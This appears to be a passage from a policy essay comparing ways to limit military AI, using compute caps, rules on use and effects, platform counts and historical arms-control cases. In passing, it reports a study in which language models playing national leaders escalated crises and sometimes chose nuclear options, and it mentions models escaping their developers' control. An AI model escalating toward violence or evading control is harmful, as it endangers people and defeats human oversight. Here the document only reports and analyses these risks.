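In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. The company in their example spends 64 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by a year, which they would use to negotiate something more durable. Auditors would have to decide which experiments count as capability research and which as safety research, so enforcing the cap would again require judging purpose.

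### What a cap on training would miss in military AI

A cap on the largest training runs would leave much of military AI unrestricted. Gupta and Reddie note in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. The table uses hypothetical thresholds to compare a general cap with three alternatives that target military use more directly.

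| | Cap on all training at 10²⁵ | Cap on military training at 10²⁴ | Rule on use and effects | Cap on uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a general model with 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Not covered | Covered if tests find it dangerous | Not covered |
| An army adapts a commercial model with 10²² operations | Not covered | Depends on whether the original training counts | Covered if it helps the army do harm | Not covered |
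| An army trains a small model to recognize tanks | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An army buys 1,000 more uncrewed aircraft | Not covered | Not covered | Covers only their software | Covered |

#### Compute limits for military AI only

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, suggest limiting compute only for military AI, which would spare civilian industry the cost. They suspect that compute tracks risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally, and call for experiments to test this. If they are right, countries could build tamper-resistant monitoring of military computing, much as they monitor nuclear material.

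The small Ukrainian models are evidence against this hypothesis, at least for drones. It might still hold for large systems that plan campaigns, but a treaty would then have to define which training is military. Suppose an army buys a commercial model trained with 10²⁵ operations and uses another 10²² to adapt it for planning air strikes. If a treaty cap of 10²⁴ covers only the army's own training, the army has used one-hundredth of its limit. If the cap also covers the original training, it applies to every civilian model that an army might buy.

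Some of the dangers that worry Fujimoto and Benz have also appeared in civilian models. They cite a 2024 study in which five off-the-shelf language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear actions. A cap on military training would not have covered any of these models. Fujimoto and Benz themselves doubt that inspectors could easily separate civilian from military software, and compare the difficulty to the one posed by biological weapons. Inspectors would also spend their time at military data centers, where governments have the most to hide.

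#### Regulating use and effects

Gupta and Reddie argue that American policy targeted compute because officials could count it, while nobody had defined the harm the policy was meant to prevent. Without a definition, they say, officials could renegotiate the thresholds whenever industrial priorities changed. Gupta and Reddie would count an AI system as weaponized if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to give material help with either. They would also count a system that is immediately able to do any of these things.

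This definition handles small systems well. It could cover a model trained on Zhousidun, a Chinese image dataset for finding radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers, while leaving out a crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find military targets. But Gupta and Reddie would also count any model that can produce working attacks on unknown software flaws, whatever its developer intended, so the definition restricts capability as well as purpose. General models sold for office work can now break into hardened test networks, so the rule would apply to the same companies as a compute threshold.

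Officials would apply the definition by testing what a system can do, such as design a new toxic molecule or recognize targets through a damaged sensor. Gupta and Reddie would still use compute thresholds, but they want test results to determine them, which could keep the thresholds from becoming outdated as quickly. If a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations passed a test that only models above 10²⁶ had passed before, officials would lower the threshold.

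The plan is meant for American agencies, however. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers can train models to do well on particular tests. Tests between rivals would also reveal sensitive information. If China let US inspectors measure how well its software recognizes ships in fog, the US Navy would learn when the software was likely to miss American destroyers.

#### Limiting weapon platforms

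In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), who works at OpenAI, considers limits on weapon platforms more workable than limits on general models because countries could keep the economic benefits of AI. Hickey takes the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent. Inspectors under that treaty counted missiles, checked their serial numbers and watched crews destroy the missiles. Inspectors could do much the same for uncrewed aircraft. If a new treaty allowed each country 500 of these aircraft, having a 501st would violate it, whatever software the aircraft carried.

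Hickey would also limit how countries combine general models with weapons, but concedes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon runs. Counting aircraft avoids that problem but misses improvements in quality. A country could keep its 500 aircraft and load a better model every few months, just as a navy under the Washington treaty could fit better range finders to the battleships it was allowed to keep.

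Software for planning, intelligence and cyberattack has no physical platform, such as an aircraft, that a treaty could count. In 2024 Hickey judged that armed forces made very limited use of general-purpose AI models because the models were still too unreliable for many military tasks. By early 2026 the American military was reportedly using Claude in the system that helped it choose targets in Iran, and a cap on aircraft would not have limited that use.

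## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments have set limits in seven of the nine cases. The talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a rule, and a treaty on AI training exists only as a proposal.

| Case | Limit | Who set it | How they checked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Germany's generating capacity, 1946 | Four occupying powers | They governed the country and dismantled plants | The US and Britain relaxed it within 17 months |
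| Warships, submarines and bombers | Fleet tonnage and gun size; how submarines and aircraft could attack | Five naval powers for tonnage, dozens of countries for attacks | Attachés and published figures | Tonnage limits expired in 1936 after Japan gave notice; the rules on attacks collapsed in war |
| German civil aircraft | Speed, altitude, load and engine power, 1922 | The First World War Allies | Inspectors reviewed designs and visited factories | The Allies gave up the limits in 1926 |
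| Chemicals and biology | Poisons and microbes held for hostile purposes | Nearly every country | Declarations and inspections for chemicals, neither required for biology | Both treaties are in force; Syria and the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear technology | Weapons in most countries; Iran's enrichment, 2015 | About 190 countries; Iran and six powers | Accounting and inspections | The treaty is in force; the US left the Iran agreement in 2018 |
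| Autonomous weapons | Nothing binding so far | 128 parties in Geneva | The drafts include no inspectors | Experts will report in 2028 |
| Software for cyberattack | Exports of strong encryption, later of intrusion tools | The US, later the Wassenaar members | Export licenses | The US dropped most encryption limits in 2000; members narrowed the intrusion rules in 2017 |
| AI chips | Performance of chips sold to China | The US | Export licenses and investigations | In force, with frequent changes |
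| AI training | Operations in a training run | Nobody yet | Proposals rely on chip counts, records and site visits | No negotiations yet |

These limits usually ended because a government that had set or accepted them no longer wanted them, as happened with Japan and the naval ratio and with the United States and the Iran agreement. None ended because a party cheated in secret. The Iran agreement had some of the most intrusive inspections ever negotiated, yet the United States left in less than three years, while the Washington naval treaty lasted 14 years without inspectors. This comparison is not a fair test of inspection, however, because governments demand the strictest inspections from the countries they trust least.

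Limits on general capacity did not last long when many civilian industries needed what they restricted, as with German electricity, German aircraft and encryption. Limits on enriched uranium, which few industries need, are the main ones that have lasted.

### Twenty-four technologies

The nine cases were chosen because they are instructive, so they cannot show how often limits succeed. Vaynman and Volpe tried to avoid this problem by covering every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution. They found 24, from torpedoes to cyber weapons. Five (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space technology) changed so much that they split each into two periods, which makes 29 episodes.

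They score each episode on distinguishability and integration. For distinguishability they ask four questions:

- Do the military and civilian versions look different?
- Do engineers develop and build them differently?
- Do armed forces deploy them in ways that civilians do not?
- How quickly could someone convert a civilian version for military use?

Integration depends on how many tasks the technology performs, how cheap it is to make and use, and how much it contributes to other inventions. It is scored separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. Every score is either high or low, and when the evidence is mixed, the score rests on a judgment about which part matters most. Drones, for example, go from high to low distinguishability in 2006, when American regulators issued the first commercial drone license. That same year, federal agencies turned the Predator, a combat drone,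 into a civilian aircraft for disaster relief by removing its weapons and advanced sensors.

The two scores produce four groups, each with its own prediction. The last column counts the episodes in which states reached some agreement.

| Technology | Predicted obstacle | Episodes | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Little | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Inspections would reveal too much, but states can often do without them | 16 | 13, plus 3 with limits imposed on defeated countries |
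| Hard to distinguish, few uses | States need close inspections, but can tolerate them | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | States need close inspections and cannot tolerate them | 5 | 1 |

The 13 agreements in the second group show how states protected their secrets. For eight kinds of weapon, including warships, machine guns and lasers, states relied entirely on their own intelligence to check compliance. For seven, they allowed only restricted inspections. (Air defenses and submarines are counted in both totals because the approach varied by type.) The Korean armistice let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go.

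Distinguishability appears to matter more than integration. States reached agreements in 15 of the 18 episodes where military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart, compared with 4 of the 11 where they were not. Integration alone makes almost no difference, with agreements in 14 of 21 highly integrated episodes and 5 of 8 less integrated ones. It seems to matter mainly when uses are hard to distinguish, but the numbers there are small, with agreements in 1 of 5 highly integrated episodes and 3 of 6 less integrated ones.

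Vaynman and Volpe's theory is hard to refute because it predicts what will make agreement difficult, other things being equal, not whether states will agree. The one agreement in the worst group is the Biological Weapons Convention, and they count it as support because it has no way to verify compliance. In the third group, they count both the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the failure of a proposed missile freeze as support for the same prediction.

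Some of the scores are also debatable. Chemistry is in the group with few uses and biotechnology since 1953 is in the group with many, although both are used throughout civilian industry and only specialized units handle chemical and biological weapons.

### Missiles and satellites

The best evidence comes from the Cold War, because the same two governments negotiated over rockets and satellites as both technologies changed.

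In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defenses. Such a freeze was difficult because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also deliver a warhead to another continent. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified R-7 missile, and American astronauts went into orbit on modified Atlas missiles. A 1962 American intelligence estimate found that the Soviet space and missile programs shared boosters and launch sites.

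The American plan therefore covered space rockets too. Each side could build as many as it liked, but would have to declare the factories, announce its production plans and explain what each rocket was for, so that neither side could stockpile them for later use as missiles. Inspectors would look at every rocket before launch. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections and the talks failed.

By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets were much easier to tell apart. Space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads for days while crews prepared them. The superpowers had moved their long-range missiles into hardened underground silos, from which they could launch at short notice. A 1971 American estimate distinguished the two without difficulty. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and in 1972 and 1979 the two countries signed agreements limiting long-range missiles,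 with each side able to check the other's compliance by satellite.

Vaynman and Volpe give a good reason to doubt that better satellites explain this change. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but analysts still could not tell what the rockets there were for. The balance of power is harder to rule out as an explanation. In 1964 the Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up, so a freeze would have locked in its disadvantage. By 1972 it had largely caught up.

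The American records also complicate the theory, under which inspections of long-range rockets should have been tolerable because the rockets had few uses. In July 1964 American officials warned that inspecting the production of re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, could reveal sensitive details of American vehicles. They privately concluded that such inspections were not in the American interest, while their negotiators kept calling for inspections in public.

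Satellites changed in the opposite direction. Early ones did one job each, and in 1969 an American analyst wrote that anyone who knew the signs could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft from public information. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no inspectors. The treaty was easy to keep because American officials thought missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply and effectively than satellites.

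During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both developed spacecraft that could approach and dock with others, an ability that can be used to repair a satellite or to wreck one. Armies and businesses were also coming to depend on satellites for navigation, communications and much else. The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79 and again in the 1980s, but never reached an agreement. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon, but they could not find a way to prove it. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that opening American space systems to inspection could create an "unacceptable risk" to military secrets.

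Poor relations between the superpowers cannot fully explain these failures. The two countries signed a missile agreement in June 1979 while the satellite talks were stalled, and banned a whole class of missiles in 1987 while another round of satellite talks was failing. But the Reagan administration had its own reasons to dislike a ban, since it was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which it tested successfully in 1985, and hoped to put missile defenses in space. These plans gave it a motive to call a ban unverifiable.

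### The missile regime's threshold

In 1987, countries that export missile technology set the Missile Technology Control Regime's threshold at a range of 300 kilometers and a payload of 500 kilograms. That is roughly what a country would need to deliver a simple nuclear warhead to a neighbor. Members normally refuse to export a drone that can carry 600 kilograms for 1,000 kilometers, which falls in Category I. They have more freedom to export one that can carry only 50 kilograms over the same distance, which falls in Category II. A quadcopter that carries a grenade for ten kilometers is in neither category.

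Vaynman and Volpe class long-range missiles since 1970 as easy to distinguish from space rockets. Yet the MTCR's own summary, *Missile Technology Control Regime*, describes the technology in a space launcher as "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. Both can be right, because an analyst can tell a silo from a launch pad in a satellite picture, but a customs officer looking at a crated rocket motor cannot tell which one it is going to. How easily the two can be distinguished therefore depends partly on the stage of a weapon's life at which a limit applies. It can also change again, since China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers like those used for missiles, and Iran's space program has tested solid-fuel rockets, which suit missiles better.

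The regime's threshold has become less suited to drones, and by 2012 it covered only 7 percent of the types available. American officials, however, complained that the rules stopped them from selling large drones that other countries were willing to sell. In 2017 the other members rejected most American proposals to loosen the rules, so the United States changed its own policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, in 2020 the United States began treating some Category I drones as Category II if they could not exceed 800 kilometers an hour.

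In September 2025 the United States went further. Gordon (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, reports that the State Department now treats large drones such as the Reaper like fighter jets instead of missiles. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, notes that it made this change unilaterally. Some critics think even this is too cautious. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for radical reform and argues that supplying more capable American missiles and drones to selected buyers would improve security. That might be true for a particular buyer, but other exporters can use the same argument for their own customers.

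China also adjusts its drone rules on its own. Under changes that took effect on November 18, 2026, exporters need a license for autopilots and engines specially designed for certain uncrewed aircraft, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that China tightened controls on some riskier items and eased procedures for products that have become common in civilian use. Autopilots have more to do with autonomy than range and payload do, so controlling them may be a better way to limit small drones, though hobbyists and farmers also need autopilots.

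### Pickup trucks, electricity and microprocessors

Motor vehicles are in the worst group, alongside cyber weapons, modern drones, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970. An army can mount a machine gun on a Toyota pickup and take it off again, leaving an ordinary truck. Britain did much the same with Ford Model Ts in the First World War. No treaty has limited such vehicles, and Vaynman and Volpe count this as strong support for their theory.

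Vaynman and Volpe exclude electricity, combustion engines and semiconductors from their 24 technologies because none is a weapon or a weapon platform by itself. An engine is a component, electricity powers other equipment, and a high-performance computer is a means of production. All three would score low on distinguishability and high on integration. Adding them would have produced more episodes without an agreement, but Vaynman and Volpe recognize that this would exaggerate the effect of technology, since states had little to gain from limiting these technologies.

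The same reasoning applies to pickup trucks, since there is no sign that any government seriously wanted to limit them. Without motor vehicles, the worst group has only four episodes, one of which produced a treaty. Another is cyber weapons, where Russia repeatedly proposed disarmament treaties at the United Nations and the United States opposed them, so politics may explain the failure as well as technology does. The anti-satellite talks are therefore the only episode in the group with detailed evidence that negotiators faced both problems at once.

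The exclusion also matters for AI, which Vaynman and Volpe describe as an enabling technology. Under their rules, AI in general would not be one of the 24 technologies, just as electricity is not. Their forecast about AI is an extrapolation from the theory, and none of the 29 episodes tests it directly. When a broad technology has a weapon application, they study only that application, such as lasers used as weapons or computer programs used to break into networks. By that approach, they would include an autonomous drone but not the model that guides it.

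A large data center might still count as a means of making weapons. Vaynman and Volpe do not treat production technologies as separate cases, but they count the plants that produce enriched uranium and plutonium as part of nuclear technology, because those plants make the essential ingredient of a bomb. A data center that trains models for cyberattack has a similar role, except that it can also train models for almost anything else.

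### Will controls on military AI fail?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look the same as civilian AI from the outside, so inspectors would need to examine its inner workings. States would refuse, because the same inspection could expose many other weapons and commercial products.

The prediction depends on which part of military AI a treaty would limit. The table applies their questions to four examples.

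| | Targeting software | Small armed drone | Large combat drone | Large AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks different from civilian versions | No | Barely | Yes | No |
| Time to convert from civilian use | Hours or days | Hours | Months or years | Minutes |
| Civilian uses | Many | Many | Few | Many |
| Prospects under the theory | Worst | Worst | Modest | Worst, if the limit depends on purpose |

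The forecast is most convincing for targeting software, which nobody has proposed a reliable way to inspect. It is also convincing for small drones, unless governments are willing to ban piloted ones too. It is much less convincing for large combat drones. A drone the size of a fighter jet needs a runway and specialized crews, and satellites can count many of them on the ground, as they counted bombers during the Cold War.

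Data centers are the hardest to classify. Nobody can tell from outside whether a building full of chips is training a model for an army or for a bank. But a treaty could limit every training run above a certain size, whatever it was for. Inspectors would then have to measure a run's size but not judge its purpose, so telling military from civilian use would matter much less. The occupiers' cap on German electricity avoided the same difficulty, but it harmed civilians badly.

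Inspections of data centers could still reveal too much. Negotiators faced a similar problem with aircraft and warships, and often solved it with satellites or restricted visits. Vaynman and Volpe rate the prospects for controlling such technologies as modest. The comparison has limits, because satellites can find a large data center but cannot measure what it computes.

States might also make military AI easier to distinguish, as they unintentionally did with missiles. They moved missiles into silos to protect them from attack, which also made verification easier. If armed forces ran their AI only in dedicated military data centers, inspectors would know where to look. But governments would be least willing to open those buildings, and a military that already rents commercial computing would have little reason to give it up.

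More than three years after the study appeared, states have not agreed on any verified limit on military AI. The text that the Geneva experts adopted in September 2026 is non-binding, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026) reports. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons has no verification, and neither does the broader one on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026. This fits the forecast but is weak evidence for it, because three years is a short time in arms control and the United States and Russia oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons for reasons beyond verification.

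### Regulating behavior

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate what countries do, rather than what they own, when limits on a technology look impossible to verify. A government can often see the effects of an attack even if it cannot inspect the software behind it. In 2015, for example, the United States and China agreed to curb hacking for commercial secrets without limiting either country's hacking tools.

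The drawback is that states can respond only after the harm is done. This is tolerable when an uncrewed ship comes too close to another vessel, because the other country can protest and the ship can keep its distance next time. It is much less tolerable when the harm is an attack on a power grid or a nuclear command system. The threat of retaliation does not prevent accidents, and it may deter an attack only if the victim can identify the attacker.

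Rules on behavior also have a poor record in war, as the submarine rules showed. They are easier to check than limits on AI software, but states are most tempted to break them in wartime, when they matter most.

### The case for limiting weapons systems

Limits on weapons systems barely affect the civilian economy, so governments can accept them without becoming poorer. Britain could scrap battleships while its shipyards went on building liners. The ban on blinding lasers did not affect surgeons or surveyors. By contrast, the broad limits on aircraft and electricity applied to Germany, which could not refuse them. When France proposed international control of airliners for all countries, the United States and several others refused to accept it outside Europe.

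The best objection to limiting weapons systems is that much of what makes an AI weapon dangerous is in its software. A cap on combat drones would not stop a country from improving the drones' software, and it would not cover AI used for planning or cyberattacks. Companies and armies can also design new weapons that fall just outside a treaty's definition, as navies did with the 10,000-ton cruiser.

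Supporters can reply that a limit may be worth having even if it doesn't address every danger. Even with better range finders, a fleet of 18 battleships could not be in as many places as a fleet of 36. Likewise, better software would make each drone more effective, but 500 drones still could not carry as many bombs as 5,000. A limit on numbers also saves both sides money and makes a surprise buildup easier to notice.

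This is a good reply for large, expensive drones and warships, but it does not help with planning software or cyberattacks. For small drones, it works only if armies give up the piloted ones they now use every day.

### The case for limiting capabilities

A capability control can cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet. The negotiators of 1899 banned gas shells but did not foresee gas released from cylinders. A limit on enriched uranium restrains every design of uranium bomb, including future ones. A cap on the largest AI training runs could similarly restrain the most capable models, whether an army wanted them for planning, intelligence or hacking. It would also apply before anyone could copy the finished model, and at a small number of sites that depend on a few chipmakers.

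Critics answer that such a cap would restrict a company developing medicines but miss the small models that guide drones in Ukraine. As training methods improved, it would also miss more of the capable models it was meant to cover.

Supporters can concede the point about drones because the cap is meant to address a different danger, from models that can break into well-defended networks or escape their developers' control. The most capable models still take a great deal of computing power to train. Companies could keep using existing models to develop medicines, and governments could lower the threshold as methods improved.

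Lowering the threshold is the weakest part of this reply, because every party would have to consent. The Allies could revise Germany's aircraft limits because Germany had no vote, and Washington can change its chip rules on its own. In the missile regime, members could not agree on new rules for drones, and the United States reinterpreted the old ones to suit itself. The United States and China might likewise reinterpret a compute threshold that had become inconvenient.

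They could avoid repeated negotiations by fixing a schedule in advance, but the schedule could easily be wrong. Suppose they agreed to cut the threshold sixfold every year, matching the central estimate of how fast training methods improve. After three years, the limit would be eight times too strict if the true rate were threefold (6³ ÷ 3³ = 8), and eight times too loose if it were twelvefold (12³ ÷ 6³ = 8).

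Nuclear and chemical arms negotiators combined the two approaches by banning weapons and monitoring the materials needed to make them. This makes cheating harder, because a government has to both hide the weapon and explain the missing material.

AI offers fewer opportunities to combine limits on weapons with limits on the underlying capabilities. A ban on using the most capable models for certain attacks could be paired with monitoring of the data centers that train and run them. Monitoring computing power would not help enforce a ban on drones that hunt people, because their software uses too little of it for anyone to notice.
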